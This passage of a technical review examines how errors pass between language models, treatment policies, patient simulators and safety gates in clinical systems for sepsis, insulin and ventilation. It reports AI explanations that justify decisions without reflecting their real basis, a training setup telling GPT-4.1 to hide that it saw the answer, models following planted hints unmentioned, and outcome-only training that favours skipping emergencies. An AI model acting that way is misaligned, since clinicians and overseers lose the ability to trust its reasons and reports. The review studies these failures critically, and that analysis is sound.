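A patient can look comfortable while their blood pressure is dangerously low. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, built MIMIC-DOS, a test set of such cases. In each case, two scores charted in the past hour indicated that the patient had no pain and was calm or lightly sedated, but mean arterial pressure had been below 65 mmHg for more than five minutes. The language models had to predict whether organ function would worsen substantially within 12 hours. The reassuring evidence came from these scores rather than the text of a note, and the test did not include a treatment policy.

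The CARE method divides the work between two language models. GPT-5 defines a scale of risk categories and suggests how new evidence might move a patient along it, but never receives the patient's values. A model running inside the hospital requests further measurements and makes the prediction. The table compares CARE with three models that made the prediction in one step, using 500 cases that worsened and 500 that did not.

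| System | Warned, among cases that worsened | Warned, among cases that did not |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 19.8% | 16.6% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 38.0% | 40.0% |
| LLaDA2.1-Flash | 93.9% | 93.1% |
| CARE (GPT-OSS with GPT-5) | 52.2% | 43.0% |

For the three single models, the warning rate depended far more on the choice of model than on whether the patient was going to worsen. Switching from GPT-OSS to LLaDA raised the rate by more than 70 percentage points, whereas the rates for worsening and stable cases differed by at most about 3 points. If a hybrid used such a prediction as part of the state, replacing one language model with another could make almost every patient appear sicker in the policy's input.

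CARE did only slightly better. Liu and colleagues drew their cases from a pool in which about 9% worsened. At that rate, only about one in ten of CARE's warnings would be correct.

The task may have been hard for reasons other than the conflict between the two kinds of evidence. The single models were again close to chance on 200 cases where the bedside scores and the blood pressure were both concerning. On MIMIC-DOS, a conventional classifier trained on 400 labelled cases reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on worsening and stable cases) of only 61%, while CARE reached 55%.

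### Errors in the reward

When a language model helps define the reward, its errors enter the policy during training and affect every patient the policy later treats, whereas a misread note usually affects one patient.

Tan and colleagues call their method CN-PR, for clinical narrative-informed preference rewards. Besides the quality score from 1 to 5, their language model, GPT-OSS-120B, gave each discharge summary a relevance score from 0 to 1, which reflects how much the summary reveals about sepsis treatment. The method then compares pairs of patients. If patient $i$ has a higher quality score than patient $j$, training adjusts the reward function to reduce

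$$\Delta_{ij}\,\eta_i\,\eta_j\,\log\!\left(1+e^{\,m_{ij}-(R_i-R_j)}\right)$$

Here $R_i$ is the total reward over patient $i$'s stay, $\Delta_{ij}$ is the difference in quality scores, and $\eta_i$ and $\eta_j$ are the relevance scores. The loss is small when patient $i$'s total reward exceeds patient $j$'s by more than the margin $m_{ij}$, which grows with $\Delta_{ij}$. Pairs with a large gap in quality and highly relevant summaries count the most.

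The resulting function gives a reward for each combination of patient state and treatment, and a policy then learns from those rewards.

Three clinicians checked the scores for 150 summaries. The language model's quality score was within one point of the clinicians' median in 98.7% of cases and matched it exactly in 74.7%, about as often as pairs of clinicians agreed exactly with each other (73.6%). Agreement on relevance was lower for both the model and the clinicians.

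Tan and colleagues also shuffled the quality scores among patients and learned the reward again. None of its correlations with patient outcomes was then larger than 0.12. With the real scores, the reward had a correlation of 0.48 with days free of organ support and −0.57 with death. This confirms that the scores carry real information. But a consistent bias in how the language model reads summaries would not cancel out over thousands of patients, as the random errors created by shuffling tend to do.

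Some of the scoring instructions are debatable. A sudden death scores 1 and a prolonged, expected death scores 2, so the reward function learns to rate the slower death higher. Discharge to a hospice usually scores 3. Yet Tan and colleagues group hospice with death in the lowest category when they evaluate outcomes by discharge destination.

In the published example of a scored summary, the model's relevance score of 0.82 may be too high. The patient had low blood pressure and low blood sugar, received two coronary stents and went home. The instructions call for a lower score when unrelated conditions dominate, and the excerpt does not mention sepsis, though the full summary may.

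### How praise in the notes can favour a worse treatment

In the same example, the language model's explanation for its quality score of 4 included the patient's rapid weaning off norepinephrine. Stopping a vasopressor quickly is often a good sign, but it can mislead if the treatment that uses more vasopressor also saves more lives.

Suppose doctors treat 100 patients with early norepinephrine and 100 similar patients with extra fluid. Survivors in both groups recover equally well and should get a score of 5, and every patient who dies gets a 2. But the summaries for the norepinephrine group describe long vasopressor courses, so the language model gives those survivors a 4.

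| | Early norepinephrine | Extra fluid |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors | 85 | 80 |
| Average score if all survivors score 5 | 4.55 | 4.40 |
| Average score if norepinephrine survivors score 4 | 3.70 | 4.40 |

The biased scores rank extra fluid higher, even though five more patients die in that group. The bias reverses the ranking once the language model scores more than about 18% of the norepinephrine survivors one point too low. CN-PR compares pairs instead of averaging, but the bias would push its reward in the same direction.

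In the check by Tan and colleagues, the language model differed from the clinicians' median by exactly one point in 24% of summaries. Errors of this size are therefore common enough that they could affect the treatment policy if they occur more often with one treatment than with another. Overall agreement with clinicians cannot be used to tell whether they do. A better check would compare the model's errors between patients who received different treatments but recovered equally well.

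Tan and colleagues trained several policies with the same algorithm but different rewards, then measured how far each patient's actual care departed from each policy. For each standard deviation of departure from the CN-PR policy, patients had 0.84 fewer days free of organ support in the first week, compared with 0.62 fewer for a policy trained only on survival. Departures from the two policies had similar associations with death.

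This encouraging result may partly reflect how patients' conditions changed, because patients who deteriorate receive higher doses, which takes their care further from a policy that favours low ones. The analysis adjusted for how sick patients were at the start but could not fully account for what happened later. Tan and colleagues describe the results as associations, not effects of treatment.

### When the language model writes the reward as code

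In *medR*, Xu and colleagues give the language model summary statistics for each variable, including how often it is missing and how strongly it correlates with death. The model never scores individual patients. It repeatedly selects variables by importance, and those with enough votes go forward. Clinicians check the selection, and the model then writes several candidate reward functions in Python.

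Each candidate contains a health score, $\Phi$, which is higher when the chosen variables are closer to healthy values and the measurements are recent. The reward at each step is the change in this score minus a cost for treatment, $\lambda C(a_t)$. Added up over a stay, the intermediate health scores cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\left[\gamma\Phi_{t+1}-\Phi_t-\lambda C(a_t)\right]=\gamma^T\Phi_T-\Phi_0-\lambda\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^tC(a_t)$$

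The starting score $\Phi_0$ does not depend on the policy, so the policy learns to finish with a high health score while using little treatment. Because the formula has no separate term for death, the language model's definition of health largely determines the policy's goal.

If the language model writes code that treats a mean arterial pressure of 55 to 65 mmHg as healthy, a patient at 58 mmHg already has a good score, and giving a vasopressor only lowers that score. The policy would learn to withhold the drug from every such patient.

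Xu and colleagues use three statistical tests to choose among the candidate rewards. The tests select for rewards that rise with survival and stable organ function, that do not give high totals to patients with outdated measurements, and that favour improvement with little treatment. They should catch a reward that points in the wrong direction for most patients, but are less likely to catch one that is wrong for a small group, because a few patients barely change a correlation across thousands. Generating several candidates may not help either, because they all come from one language model with the same instructions and can share a mistake.

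The tests can contain errors too. As printed, the formula for the survival test gives credit whenever a patient's organ-failure score stays close to its value on admission, so a patient who improves gets no more credit than one who gets worse. The accompanying text describes a test for worsening, so this may be only a misprint, but the same error in the code could lead to the wrong choice of reward.

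Xu and colleagues report estimated policy values above the clinicians' by 77.3% for sepsis treatment, 66.7% for ventilation and 60.3% for dialysis. These estimates use past records to evaluate the finished policies, and do not show how often the language model wrote a faulty reward or whether the tests removed it.

### Errors in proposed doses

The third route is the most direct, because the language model proposes the treatment itself. Luo's Oxford doctoral thesis, *Dynamic Treatment Regime for Electronic Health Record* (2025), tested language models as insulin planners in a diabetes simulator and compared Qwen2.5 and LLaMA3 models with small policies trained by reinforcement learning. Some prompts included clinical knowledge about insulin, and some asked the model to reason step by step.

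The language models sometimes matched or outperformed the trained policies when their prompts included clinical knowledge. Luo also found clear failures in the language models' reasoning, including mismatched units and unsafe doses, so a model that does well on average can still occasionally propose a dangerous treatment.

A unit error is especially serious at this interface. Suppose a language model outputs a rate of 1.2 units of insulin per hour, but the software reads it as 1.2 units per minute. The proposed rate is then 60 times too high. It would still be below the 2 U/min ceiling in the insulin controller by Lops and colleagues, so only the fusion rule and the limit on rate changes would reduce it. The opposite mistake would leave the patient with almost no insulin, which is less obvious at first because glucose rises gradually.

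In R-LLMC, the numerical model can reject a bad proposal, but it cannot choose a good dose that the language model did not propose. If the language model gives the best dose a 5% chance and the system draws eight candidates, that dose will be missing about two times in three.

Nor will the numerical model always reject a bad proposal, because its estimates are least reliable for doses that clinicians rarely gave.

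### Timing, reach and visibility

| Where the error enters | When | Patients affected | What a clinician could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | At any review, and sometimes at every later one | Usually one, but more if many notes use the same misread wording | A wrong fact, if the screen shows the summary next to the original note |
| Reward | Before the system is in use | Potentially every patient | Very little, because each dose follows from the same faulty goal |
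| Proposed dose | At each decision | Usually one, or every patient if the software always confuses two units | An extreme dose, but probably not a good option missing from the list |

Reward errors are the hardest to see at the bedside, because a clinician can check a summary against the patient's notes but has nothing to check a reward against. Reviewers have the best chance of finding the error before training, when they can still read the scores or the code. After training, the error may appear only as a pattern across many patients, such as vasopressors that consistently start late.

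Researchers have measured parts of each route in sepsis, ventilation or insulin systems, but they have not traced a known language-model error all the way to a changed dose. For the route through the policy's state input, they have measured how adding, summarising or removing text changes a policy's estimated value, and they have observed one ventilation policy change its action after a new note. How often a missed illness or a wrong unit would change the dose can only be inferred.

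Tan and colleagues measured how often the language model disagreed with clinicians, and showed that random scores produce a useless reward. They did not train a policy on deliberately biased scores, so the harm in the norepinephrine example is also an inference. Luo found the errors in proposed doses when language models worked alone. The effect of a wrong unit inside a hybrid has so far only been calculated, like that of the misplaced decimal point in the insulin example.

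## Errors that pass from the policy or patient simulator into the language model

In some hybrids, the language model mainly receives information from the other components. A patient simulator may predict how a dose will affect the patient, and a wrong prediction can lead the language model to choose the wrong dose. A policy may instead supply a finished decision for the language model to explain. If that decision is wrong, the language model may justify it convincingly, which doesn't change the dose but makes the mistake harder to notice.

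### How SepsisAgent uses its simulator

In SepsisAgent, which Wu and colleagues published in May 2026, a language model consults a patient simulator before it chooses fluids and vasopressors. The simulator is a small neural network trained on 20,092 intensive care stays in the MIMIC-IV dataset. The simulator takes the patient's history and one of the usual 25 actions, and predicts the patient's measurements four hours later. It also estimates the risk of death within 90 days. Given one patient who died and one who survived, it assigns the higher risk to the one who died about 80% of the time.

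For each measurement, the simulator calculates an expected value and a spread, which indicates how uncertain the prediction is. The language model receives only a single number, so a prediction based on very few similar patients looks as precise as one based on thousands.

At each review, the language model proposes up to three treatments and receives a predicted outcome for each. It can then propose others or prescribe one. Wu and colleagues call this loop propose, simulate and refine.

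They trained the language model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, in three stages:

1. It learned from about 100,000 examples written by GPT-4.1, which covered predicting death, predicting the need for vasopressors and reasoning towards a treatment.
2. It imitated about 1,000 worked examples of consulting the simulator, each ending in the treatment that the clinician had actually given.
3. It practised on simulated patients through reinforcement learning, with about 3,000 training trajectories.

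In the third stage, the agent earned 15 points if the simulated patient survived and lost 15 if the patient died. It also received smaller rewards based on changes in lactate and organ function, and lost 10 points for breaking a guideline rule. The rules call for early fluid, and for vasopressors if blood pressure stays low, but none sets an upper limit on fluid. The agent therefore had to learn the harm of excess fluid mostly from the simulator. If the simulator underestimates that harm, the agent will probably give too much fluid.

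### General models given the same simulator

Wu and colleagues also gave the simulator to three general-purpose models without special training. They tested each model on 725 past episodes, first alone, then with the simulator, then with the simulator and a short guideline text. They counted an action as overdosing if it gave a high vasopressor dose when mean arterial pressure was already above 95 mmHg.

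| Model | Alone | With simulator | With simulator and guideline text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 2.18% | 2.87% | 1.60% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 2.58% | 2.60% | 1.16% |
| o3 | 1.57% | 1.72% | 0.24% |

Overdosing rose slightly in all three models when they gained the simulator. At about 11.6 decisions per episode, the increases amount to roughly 58 extra overdoses for GPT-4.1-mini, 13 for o3 and 2 for Gemini-3-Flash, among some 8,400 decisions each. The Gemini-3-Flash increase could easily be chance. SepsisAgent's overdose rate was 0.14%, and the clinicians' was 0.19%.

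Four medically trained reviewers from emergency medicine then checked the failures in a sample of 241 episodes. Overdosing occurred in 7.1% of episodes (17) with o3, 7.8% with Gemini-3-Flash and 10.3% with GPT-4.1-mini, compared with 0.8% (two episodes) with SepsisAgent. These figures probably describe the general models without the guideline text, because at o3's rate with that text, 241 episodes would contain only about seven overdoses.

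Wu and colleagues conclude that the general models followed short-term improvements, such as a quick rise in blood pressure, and neglected later harm. This is plausible, but the check did not test any models without the simulator, so it cannot show how many of the failures the simulator caused. The explanation also fits Gemini-3-Flash poorly, because its clearest change was in the opposite direction. The share of its decisions that left severe low blood pressure almost untreated rose from 1.19% to 1.90%.

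Language models also overtreat when no simulator is involved. *RealICU* (2026), which tested language-model agents on intensive care records, found that they tend to recognise part of a syndrome and propose the full set of treatments for it before ruling out contraindications. Of the 394 failures it classified, 135 concerned blood pressure and vasopressors, and 64 concerned fluid volume.

Newer models have replaced all three that Wu and colleagues tested, so the rates may not hold for current ones. Their broader result, that access to a simulator does not by itself make a model's treatment choices safer, still needs testing on each new model.

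### A hard case in SepsisAgent's own trace

Wu and colleagues publish a record of SepsisAgent treating a simulated 76-year-old man. At the start his blood pressure is acceptable and his lactate slightly raised. His oxygen saturation is only 91% although he is breathing pure oxygen, which indicates a serious lung problem. The agent queries the simulator on three amounts of fluid, all without a vasopressor, and chooses the largest.

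| Measurement | At the start | Predicted, low fluid | Predicted, medium fluid | Predicted, very high fluid | Four hours after very high fluid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean arterial pressure (mmHg) | 69.8 | 70.3 | 80.7 | 82.6 | 77.1 |
| Lactate (mmol/L) | 2.6 | 2.3 | 2.8 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Oxygen saturation (%) | 91.2 | 99.5 | 91.3 | 90.2 | 91.2 |
| Heart rate (per minute) | 63.9 | 50.9 | 60.6 | 81.6 | 53.7 |
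| Platelets (thousand/µL) | 151 | 58.8 | 220.3 | 180.5 | 130.8 |
| Urine (mL per 4 hours) | 600 | 55.6 | 1,719.3 | 679.3 | 701.4 |

Some of these predictions are not believable. A different amount of fluid would not move the platelet count from 59 to 220 in four hours. The medium option's blood pressures are also inconsistent. The predicted mean is 80.7, but the predicted systolic pressure of 104.8 and diastolic pressure of 38.8 give a mean of about 61 by the usual formula, which is below the target of 65.

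The paper describes the simulator's outputs as expected values, but they look more like random draws, because the same patient and treatment produced a heart rate of 81.6 in the preview and 53.7 afterwards. If they are random draws, the option that looks best may look best only by chance, just as a policy that picks the highest of several noisy action values tends to pick an overestimate.

The agent justifies its choice with the predicted lactate, blood pressure and urine output. It does not mention oxygen saturation, although the simulator predicted 99.5% with low fluid and 90.2% with very high fluid. The 99.5% may be as unreliable as the platelet counts, but the agent gives no reason for using some predictions and ignoring others.

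Four hours later, the simulator returns a value of −10.7 for AST, a liver enzyme, which is impossible because a concentration cannot be negative. The agent notes "mild increases in liver enzymes", which is true of another enzyme, ALT, and continues. The AST error probably does no harm by itself, because the treatment does not depend on that value, but it is a clear sign that the simulator could be wrong about other values too.

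By hour 48, the patient's pressure (86.5 mmHg) and lactate (1.2 mmol/L) are normal, but the agent still orders the highest level of fluid and describes this as appropriate "especially in the early phase of sepsis management". His creatinine has risen from 0.9 mg/dL at hour 4 to 1.6, and his urine output has dropped from 701 to 185 mL per four hours. Under the usual criteria, a creatinine rise of 0.3 mg/dL within 48 hours is enough to diagnose acute kidney injury, but the agent reports no evidence of it.

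The simulator predicted that the patient would be stable under all three treatments the agent proposed, so its predictions did not favor this dose. All three included at least a medium amount of fluid, so the agent received no prediction for stopping fluid. A simulator can correct a poor choice only if the language model proposes a better one for it to simulate.

Wu and colleagues' evaluation does not count the hour-48 order as unsafe, because their definition of overdosing covers only vasopressors. SepsisAgent's low overdosing rate is therefore no evidence that it avoids giving too much fluid, although they credit it with avoiding fluid overload in another case. The hour-52 message that the patient can leave intensive care is also weak evidence that the treatment was safe, because it comes from the same simulator that supplied the impossible enzyme value.

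### Accepting a tool's output, or ignoring it

Language models can also misuse a simulator that makes no errors. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, tested nine models on games, navigation and robot tasks, with an exact copy of the environment as the simulator. Most models outside the GPT-5 family did worse on average when they could use the simulator. Across these tasks and a set of visual questions, agents misused about 15% of the predictions.

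Some of the models used the simulator in fewer than 1% of cases, so over-trust is only one possible problem. Another model in SepsisAgent's place might ignore a correct warning about fluid.

Clinical agents have similar trouble with unreliable record systems. In *MedToolFault and MedGuard*, Zhan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) deliberately introduced faults into agents' tools for reading and updating patient records. Some faults returned outdated values, incomplete histories or another patient's data, and others were timeouts or interface errors. When faults were added to tasks that a model could otherwise solve, it failed in 32.2% to 67.8% of runs, depending on the model. Most of the models were small.

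Explicit instructions on how to recover clearly helped only one of the three models. Success under faults rose from 49.0% to 59.9% for Ministral-3-8B, but fell slightly for Qwen3.5-9B (53.8% to 51.2%) and GPT-OSS-20B (70.0% to 69.4%). Prompting SepsisAgent to watch for impossible values might therefore achieve little.

Developers could instead pass the simulator's spread to the language model with each prediction. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) offers indirect support. In that study, language models abandoned correct diagnoses after clinicians argued for wrong ones, but stating the clinician's uncertainty could substantially change the models' responses. It is not yet known whether stating the spread would have the same effect on how models respond to simulator predictions.

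### Explaining a decision made elsewhere

When a policy has already chosen the treatment, the language model can also give a convincing explanation that doesn't reflect the policy's reasoning, even if every medical fact in it is correct. Such an explanation has high *plausibility*, meaning that it seems convincing to a reader, but low *faithfulness*, which *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) defines as the extent to which an explanation truthfully reflects the reasoning behind an answer.

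In the sepsis system that Kumar and colleagues published in January 2026, this problem comes from the design. The language model, LLaMA3.2-Vision, has to justify a treatment that the policy and two supporting classifiers have already chosen, and it does not receive the policy's estimated values for the alternatives.

The language model receives medical knowledge from a search whose query already includes the chosen treatment. If the policy wrongly chooses a vasopressor, the search will tend to return passages about when vasopressors are appropriate, which give the language model good material for justifying the mistake.

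The patient from the start of this report shows how easy such a defence can be. At noon, after a litre of fluid, the blood pressure was 63 mmHg, the lactate had fallen a little and the patient needed more oxygen. A language model could justify either of two treatments:

- **Norepinephrine:** "Pressure remains below 65 after a litre of fluid, and the rising oxygen requirement suggests that more fluid could worsen breathing."
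- **More fluid:** "Pressure and lactate improved after the first litre, and the patient has not yet received 30 mL per kilogram."

Both explanations are accurate, so neither helps a clinician judge whether the policy chose well. The policy may have chosen the dose because it had the highest of 25 estimated values, and that estimate may have come from two similar patients. A faithful rationale would have to include this information, but the language model never receives it.

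Kumar and colleagues report that their system matched the clinicians' treatment 83% of the time, but only half the time when it recommended fluid alone. Some of the mismatched recommendations may have been good advice, but the language model would write a rationale for all of them.

The paper gives two sample rationales, described as clinically sound, but reports no test of their faithfulness. One attributes vasopressor treatment to "persistent hypotension (MAP < 65 mmHg) and elevated lactate". In the paper's analysis of one of the classifiers, the top predictors of treatment were oxygen saturation, platelets and blood pressure. Ethnicity was sixth, and lactate is not on the published list. The rationale may still be right, because the list averages over many patients and other parts of the system may have used lactate. But if ethnicity did influence a recommendation, a clinician would want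 to know, and a rationale written this way would be unlikely to mention it.

Training can also teach a model to write reasoning that fits a decision already made. For SepsisAgent's first training stage, Wu and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 the doctor's actual decision, asked for reasoning that led to it, and told GPT-4.1 not to mention that it had seen the decision. SepsisAgent learned from these explanations, which may be one reason its own explanation at hour 48 reads so smoothly.

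### Tests of faithfulness in medicine

Researchers have tested whether language models explain their own medical answers faithfully, though mostly on exam questions. The 2026 review *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* calls faithfulness the clearest gap in current evaluations.

Afolabi and colleagues tested GPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 questions. Each model listed up to five reasoning steps and quoted the part of the question that supported each one. The researchers then blanked out one quoted passage at a time and asked the question again. Only about 10% of these removals changed the answer. This figure understates how much the evidence matters, because a question may contain several good reasons for an answer, and a model can still reach that answer when one is missing.

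In another test, which is closer to what happens in a hybrid, they added a line to each question stating that a particular wrong option was correct. The models chose that option in 74% to 85% of cases, and their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. GPT-5 and Gemini almost never mentioned the added line in their explanations. Claude mentioned it about half the time but followed it about as often as the others.

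A policy's recommendation could act as a similar hint if a hybrid system shows it to a language model and then asks for a second opinion. The model might agree because it has seen the answer, yet present that answer as the result of its own reasoning. The comparison is limited because a model may reasonably treat a flat statement about the correct answer as an instruction. Asking for the second opinion before revealing the policy's choice would be safer.

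*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) reports a similar removal test with six models and 150 questions. Removing a concept the model had cited as important changed the answer 23.3% of the time. The rate was lower for correct answers (21.2%) than for incorrect ones (39.8%), and Bolla and colleagues infer that correct answers often come from shortcuts.

That inference is doubtful, because the faithfulness score also rises when a model's answers are unstable. A program that picked one of five options at random would change its answer after 80% of removals and appear highly faithful. Models may simply be less stable on questions they get wrong. A better test would also repeat the unchanged question and subtract the rate at which the answer changes anyway.

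They also found that pairs of models gave the same answer 81% of the time but shared only 8.8% of the concepts they cited. Different models can therefore give very different explanations for the same decision.

A correct treatment recommendation can also come with a wrong justification. In *Agentic systems for breast cancer treatment recommendations* (2026), 17 errors (22.7%) were accurate recommendations with an incorrect justification, and another 15 were wrong or imprecise recommendations. A clinician who checks the justification might reject good advice because of the faulty justification, or accept bad advice because its justification looks sound.

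Supporting material can make errors harder to catch. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), physicians resisted wrong advice 92% of the time when it had no supporting citation and 35% of the time when it had one. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) reports a related weakness in language-model reviewers, whose detection of misreported clinical values fell by 0.18 when they were shown an agent's reasoning.

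None of these studies tested a language model explaining a separate treatment policy. To test this, researchers could remove a finding from the policy's input and record whether the policy's dose changes. If it does but the language model's rationale never mentions the finding, the rationale has left out something that affected the dose. Researchers could also replace the policy's dose with a deliberately bad one. If the rationale is just as persuasive, clinicians should not treat it as support for the dose.

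### When the language model is itself the policy

These tests require separating the policy from the language model, but in SepsisAgent the boundary between them is already less clear. After training, its language model became better at predicting which patients would need vasopressors, even without the simulator. This is a benefit, as Wu and colleagues say, but the model may have learned the simulator's mistakes in the same way, and disconnecting the simulator would not remove them.

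When one language model gathers the information, chooses the treatment and explains it, there is no interface between policy and language model. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (Murphy and Saenz, 2026) studied such a model, MedGemma-4B, in three synthetic tasks: reviewing medication refills, diagnosing acute chest or abdominal pain, and adjusting anticoagulant treatment. The study shows how reinforcement learning can change a language model's clinical decisions, although the system is not a hybrid.

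The model could ask about one finding at a time before choosing an action. Its score was

$$R=U(\mu,a)-0.03\,n$$

where $U$ is the value of action $a$ for a patient whose true condition is $\mu$, and $n$ is the number of questions asked. With *outcome-only* rewards, training used just this final score. With *dense* rewards, the model also earned credit for each question that reduced uncertainty about the patient's condition. Murphy and Saenz used the final score alone to evaluate both versions.

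| Task and training | Average score | Score in high-risk cases | Questions per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, before reinforcement learning | 0.251 | 0.160 | 2.5 |
| Diagnosis, outcome-only | 0.285 | 0.098 | 1.8 |
| Diagnosis, dense | 0.313 | 0.157 | 2.1 |
| Refills, before reinforcement learning | 0.318 | 0.195 | 2.8 |
| Refills, outcome-only | 0.431 | 0.032 | 1.3 |
| Refills, dense | 0.415 | 0.043 | 1.6 |

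In both tasks, outcome-only training raised the average score, but the model asked fewer questions and did worse in high-risk cases. Training can reward a model that misses emergencies if they are rare enough to have little effect on the average. In one high-risk diagnostic case, the best possible policy asked four questions, ordered emergency treatment and scored 0.83. The outcome-only model usually asked one question, admitted the patient without emergency treatment and scored 0.17. Only two of the 60 test cases were high-risk, so losing 0.66 points on both lowers the average by 0.022, while asking one fewer question in every case raises it by 0.03.

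Dense rewards helped in diagnosis but did not protect high-risk patients in the refill task. For anticoagulants, a moderate credit brought the number of questions close to the ideal but slightly lowered the average score, and doubling it made the model ask too many. The high-risk results are uncertain because they come from two diagnostic cases and seven refill cases. Murphy and Saenz repeated the training with different random seeds only for the main diagnostic comparison.

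In a hybrid, testers can compare the policy's recommendation with the language model's output, but when the language model chooses the action itself, they have only its questions, its final action and any explanation it gives. The questions are the most useful because they show whether the model obtained the necessary information before acting.

*Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026) describes Decision2Care, an agent for emergency and intensive care. For each decision, from choosing an investigation to selecting a treatment, a decision model returns a probability for every available option instead of writing its choice as text. The developers ran it on 546 past emergency admissions covering 12 diseases. A tester can change one finding and measure how far each probability moves, without relying on the model's own explanation of its choice.

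## Automatic checks that can block a recommendation

An error in the language model, the policy or the simulator reaches the patient only when a clinician or a pump acts on the resulting recommendation. An automatic check can block the recommendation just before that happens. Developers call these checks gates, shields or safety layers, but they use these names for several different mechanisms.

### Blocks, clipped doses, deferrals and preferences

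Suppose a policy recommends norepinephrine at 0.6 µg/kg/min and the hospital has set a limit of 0.5. A check could respond in four ways.

| Response | What the check does | What the patient receives |
|---|---|---|
| Block | Stops the recommendation | Whatever the system does by default, such as no change in the drug |
| Clipped dose | Lowers the dose to 0.5 | A dose the policy did not choose |
| Deferral | Withholds the recommendation and calls a clinician | Whatever the clinician decides, after a delay |
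| Preference | Makes 0.6 less likely to win among the options | Possibly still 0.6 |

Blocks and deferrals are both vetoes, because they keep a recommendation from going ahead on its own. Clipping lets the recommendation go ahead with an altered dose, as with the rate limiter in the insulin controller by Lops and colleagues. A preference, such as R-LLMC's disagreement threshold, does not stop a recommendation.

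Published descriptions can blur these differences. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write that their shield for diabetes treatment blocks dangerous recommendations, but its formula is

$$\pi_{\text{shielded}}(a\mid s)=\text{softmax}\big(\log\pi(a\mid s)+M(s,a)\big)$$

Here $M$ is a finite bonus or penalty, and the softmax rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If the policy assigns a dangerous dose a probability of 90% and the penalty is 3, the dose still has a probability of 31%, and only an infinite penalty would block it completely.

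### Fixed rules

Rules can cap a dose, forbid a drug for patients with a certain allergy, or require a recent measurement before a recommendation goes out. Wu, Nagori and Kamaleswaran (2026), in *Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk*, tested 15 such rules on language models that answer clinical questions. These systems had no separate treatment policy.

The model must fill in a "safety card" with each answer, stating what kind of action the answer recommends, how confident the model is, what information is missing and which patient's record it consulted. The rules then compare the card, the answer and the context. One rule catches answers that contain a drug dose but are labeled general education on the card. Another blocks the answer outright if the model looked up the wrong patient. For most other violations, the system returns the answer to the model for repair,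 at most twice, and then escalates the case to a clinician.

Wu and colleagues tested five models on 200 synthetic scenarios and 200 scenarios derived from hospital records. The table shows the results for the synthetic set. A violation is a breach of the study's own rules. With handoff, a message advising the user to consult a healthcare provider replaces every blocked or escalated answer. Without handoff, the model's answer counts as delivered.

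| Model | Violations with no checks | Violations with checks and handoff | Answers delivered with handoff | Violations with checks, no handoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 65.0% | 3.0% | 21.5% | 79.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.5% | 1.0% | 65.5% | 34.5% |
| Meditron 7B | 24.0% | 3.0% | 88.5% | 13.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.0% | 0.0% | 99.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 6.5% | 1.0% | 99.0% | 2.0% |

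With handoff, all five models look safe, but Qwen does so by withholding nearly four in five answers, which clinicians would have to handle. Without handoff, Qwen's violation rate is higher than with no checks. The scoring may explain part of the increase, because this figure equals the study's strict rate, which counts every blocked or escalated answer as a violation.

Differences in repair success account for much of the gap between models. Qwen often failed to produce a valid safety card, and fewer than 10% of its repairs succeeded, compared with at least 75% for Sonnet and Gemma. In a larger test of 2,935 scenarios from three hospitals, Llama 3.1 70B broke the rules in 24.9% of cases without checks, 2.4% with checks but no handoff, and 0.0% with both.

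### Uncertainty thresholds

A system can also call a clinician when its estimates look unreliable. *Reinforcement Learning enhanced Online Adaptive Clinical Decision Support* (Qin, Yu and Wang, 2025) combines a treatment policy with a patient simulator (a "digital twin"), fixed rules that can block a recommendation, and queries to experts. A language model explains the recommendations but does not choose them.

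Five neural networks each estimate the value of every treatment. For treatment $a$, let $\mu_a$ be the average of the five estimates and $\sigma_a$ their standard deviation. The system queries an expert if

$$\tanh\left(\max_a\frac{\sigma_a}{|\mu_a|+\epsilon}\right)>0.2$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. In practice, a query follows when the standard deviation for at least one treatment exceeds about 20% of the average. Estimates of 45, 48, 50, 52 and 55 have a ratio of only 0.08, so they would not trigger one.

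The ratio of the standard deviation to the average depends heavily on how close the average is to zero. A standard deviation of 0.5 around an average of 1 triggers a query, but a standard deviation of 15 around an average of 100 does not. More seriously, networks trained on the same records can produce the same wrong value, especially for rarely used doses.

The queries are also mainly for collecting training data. The system holds uncertain cases until it has enough for a batch, then picks a varied selection for the expert. This is too slow for a patient in septic shock, but a separate rule responds to critically low oxygen with a conservative treatment and an expert query.

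Qin and colleagues tested the system on synthetic patients with ten variables and five possible treatments, and made the patients older partway through. Their method queried the expert in 13% of steps, compared with 14% to 21% for four alternatives. All five methods had a safety score of 1.0.

That score is the share of steps that pass the gate without a fallback or an expert override, so it cannot detect hazards the gate does not check for. In an earlier test with the same kind of score, one method earned less than half the average return of the others, but all of them scored 0.999. The scores are also surprisingly high. About a third of the synthetic patients start with a glucose level outside the gate's permitted range, so more steps should have failed if the gate checked glucose at every step.

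Even a good measure of uncertainty misses dangerous decisions made with high confidence. In *Tiered Agentic Oversight* (2025), Kim, Jeong and colleagues found that language-model reviewers in their system often requested human review when the reviewers' confidence was above 0.9, mainly in cases the reviewers rated as high or critical risk. In *Learning to Compress Time-to-Control* (2026), Singh, Gupta and colleagues propose sending a chronic disease decision to a clinician if either its uncertainty or its risk is high.

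### The argument that a rule layer is enough

A rule layer is attractive because it seems to make faults in the language model or the policy irrelevant, since it blocks any dose that breaks the rules. People can read the rules, and software can apply them the same way every time.

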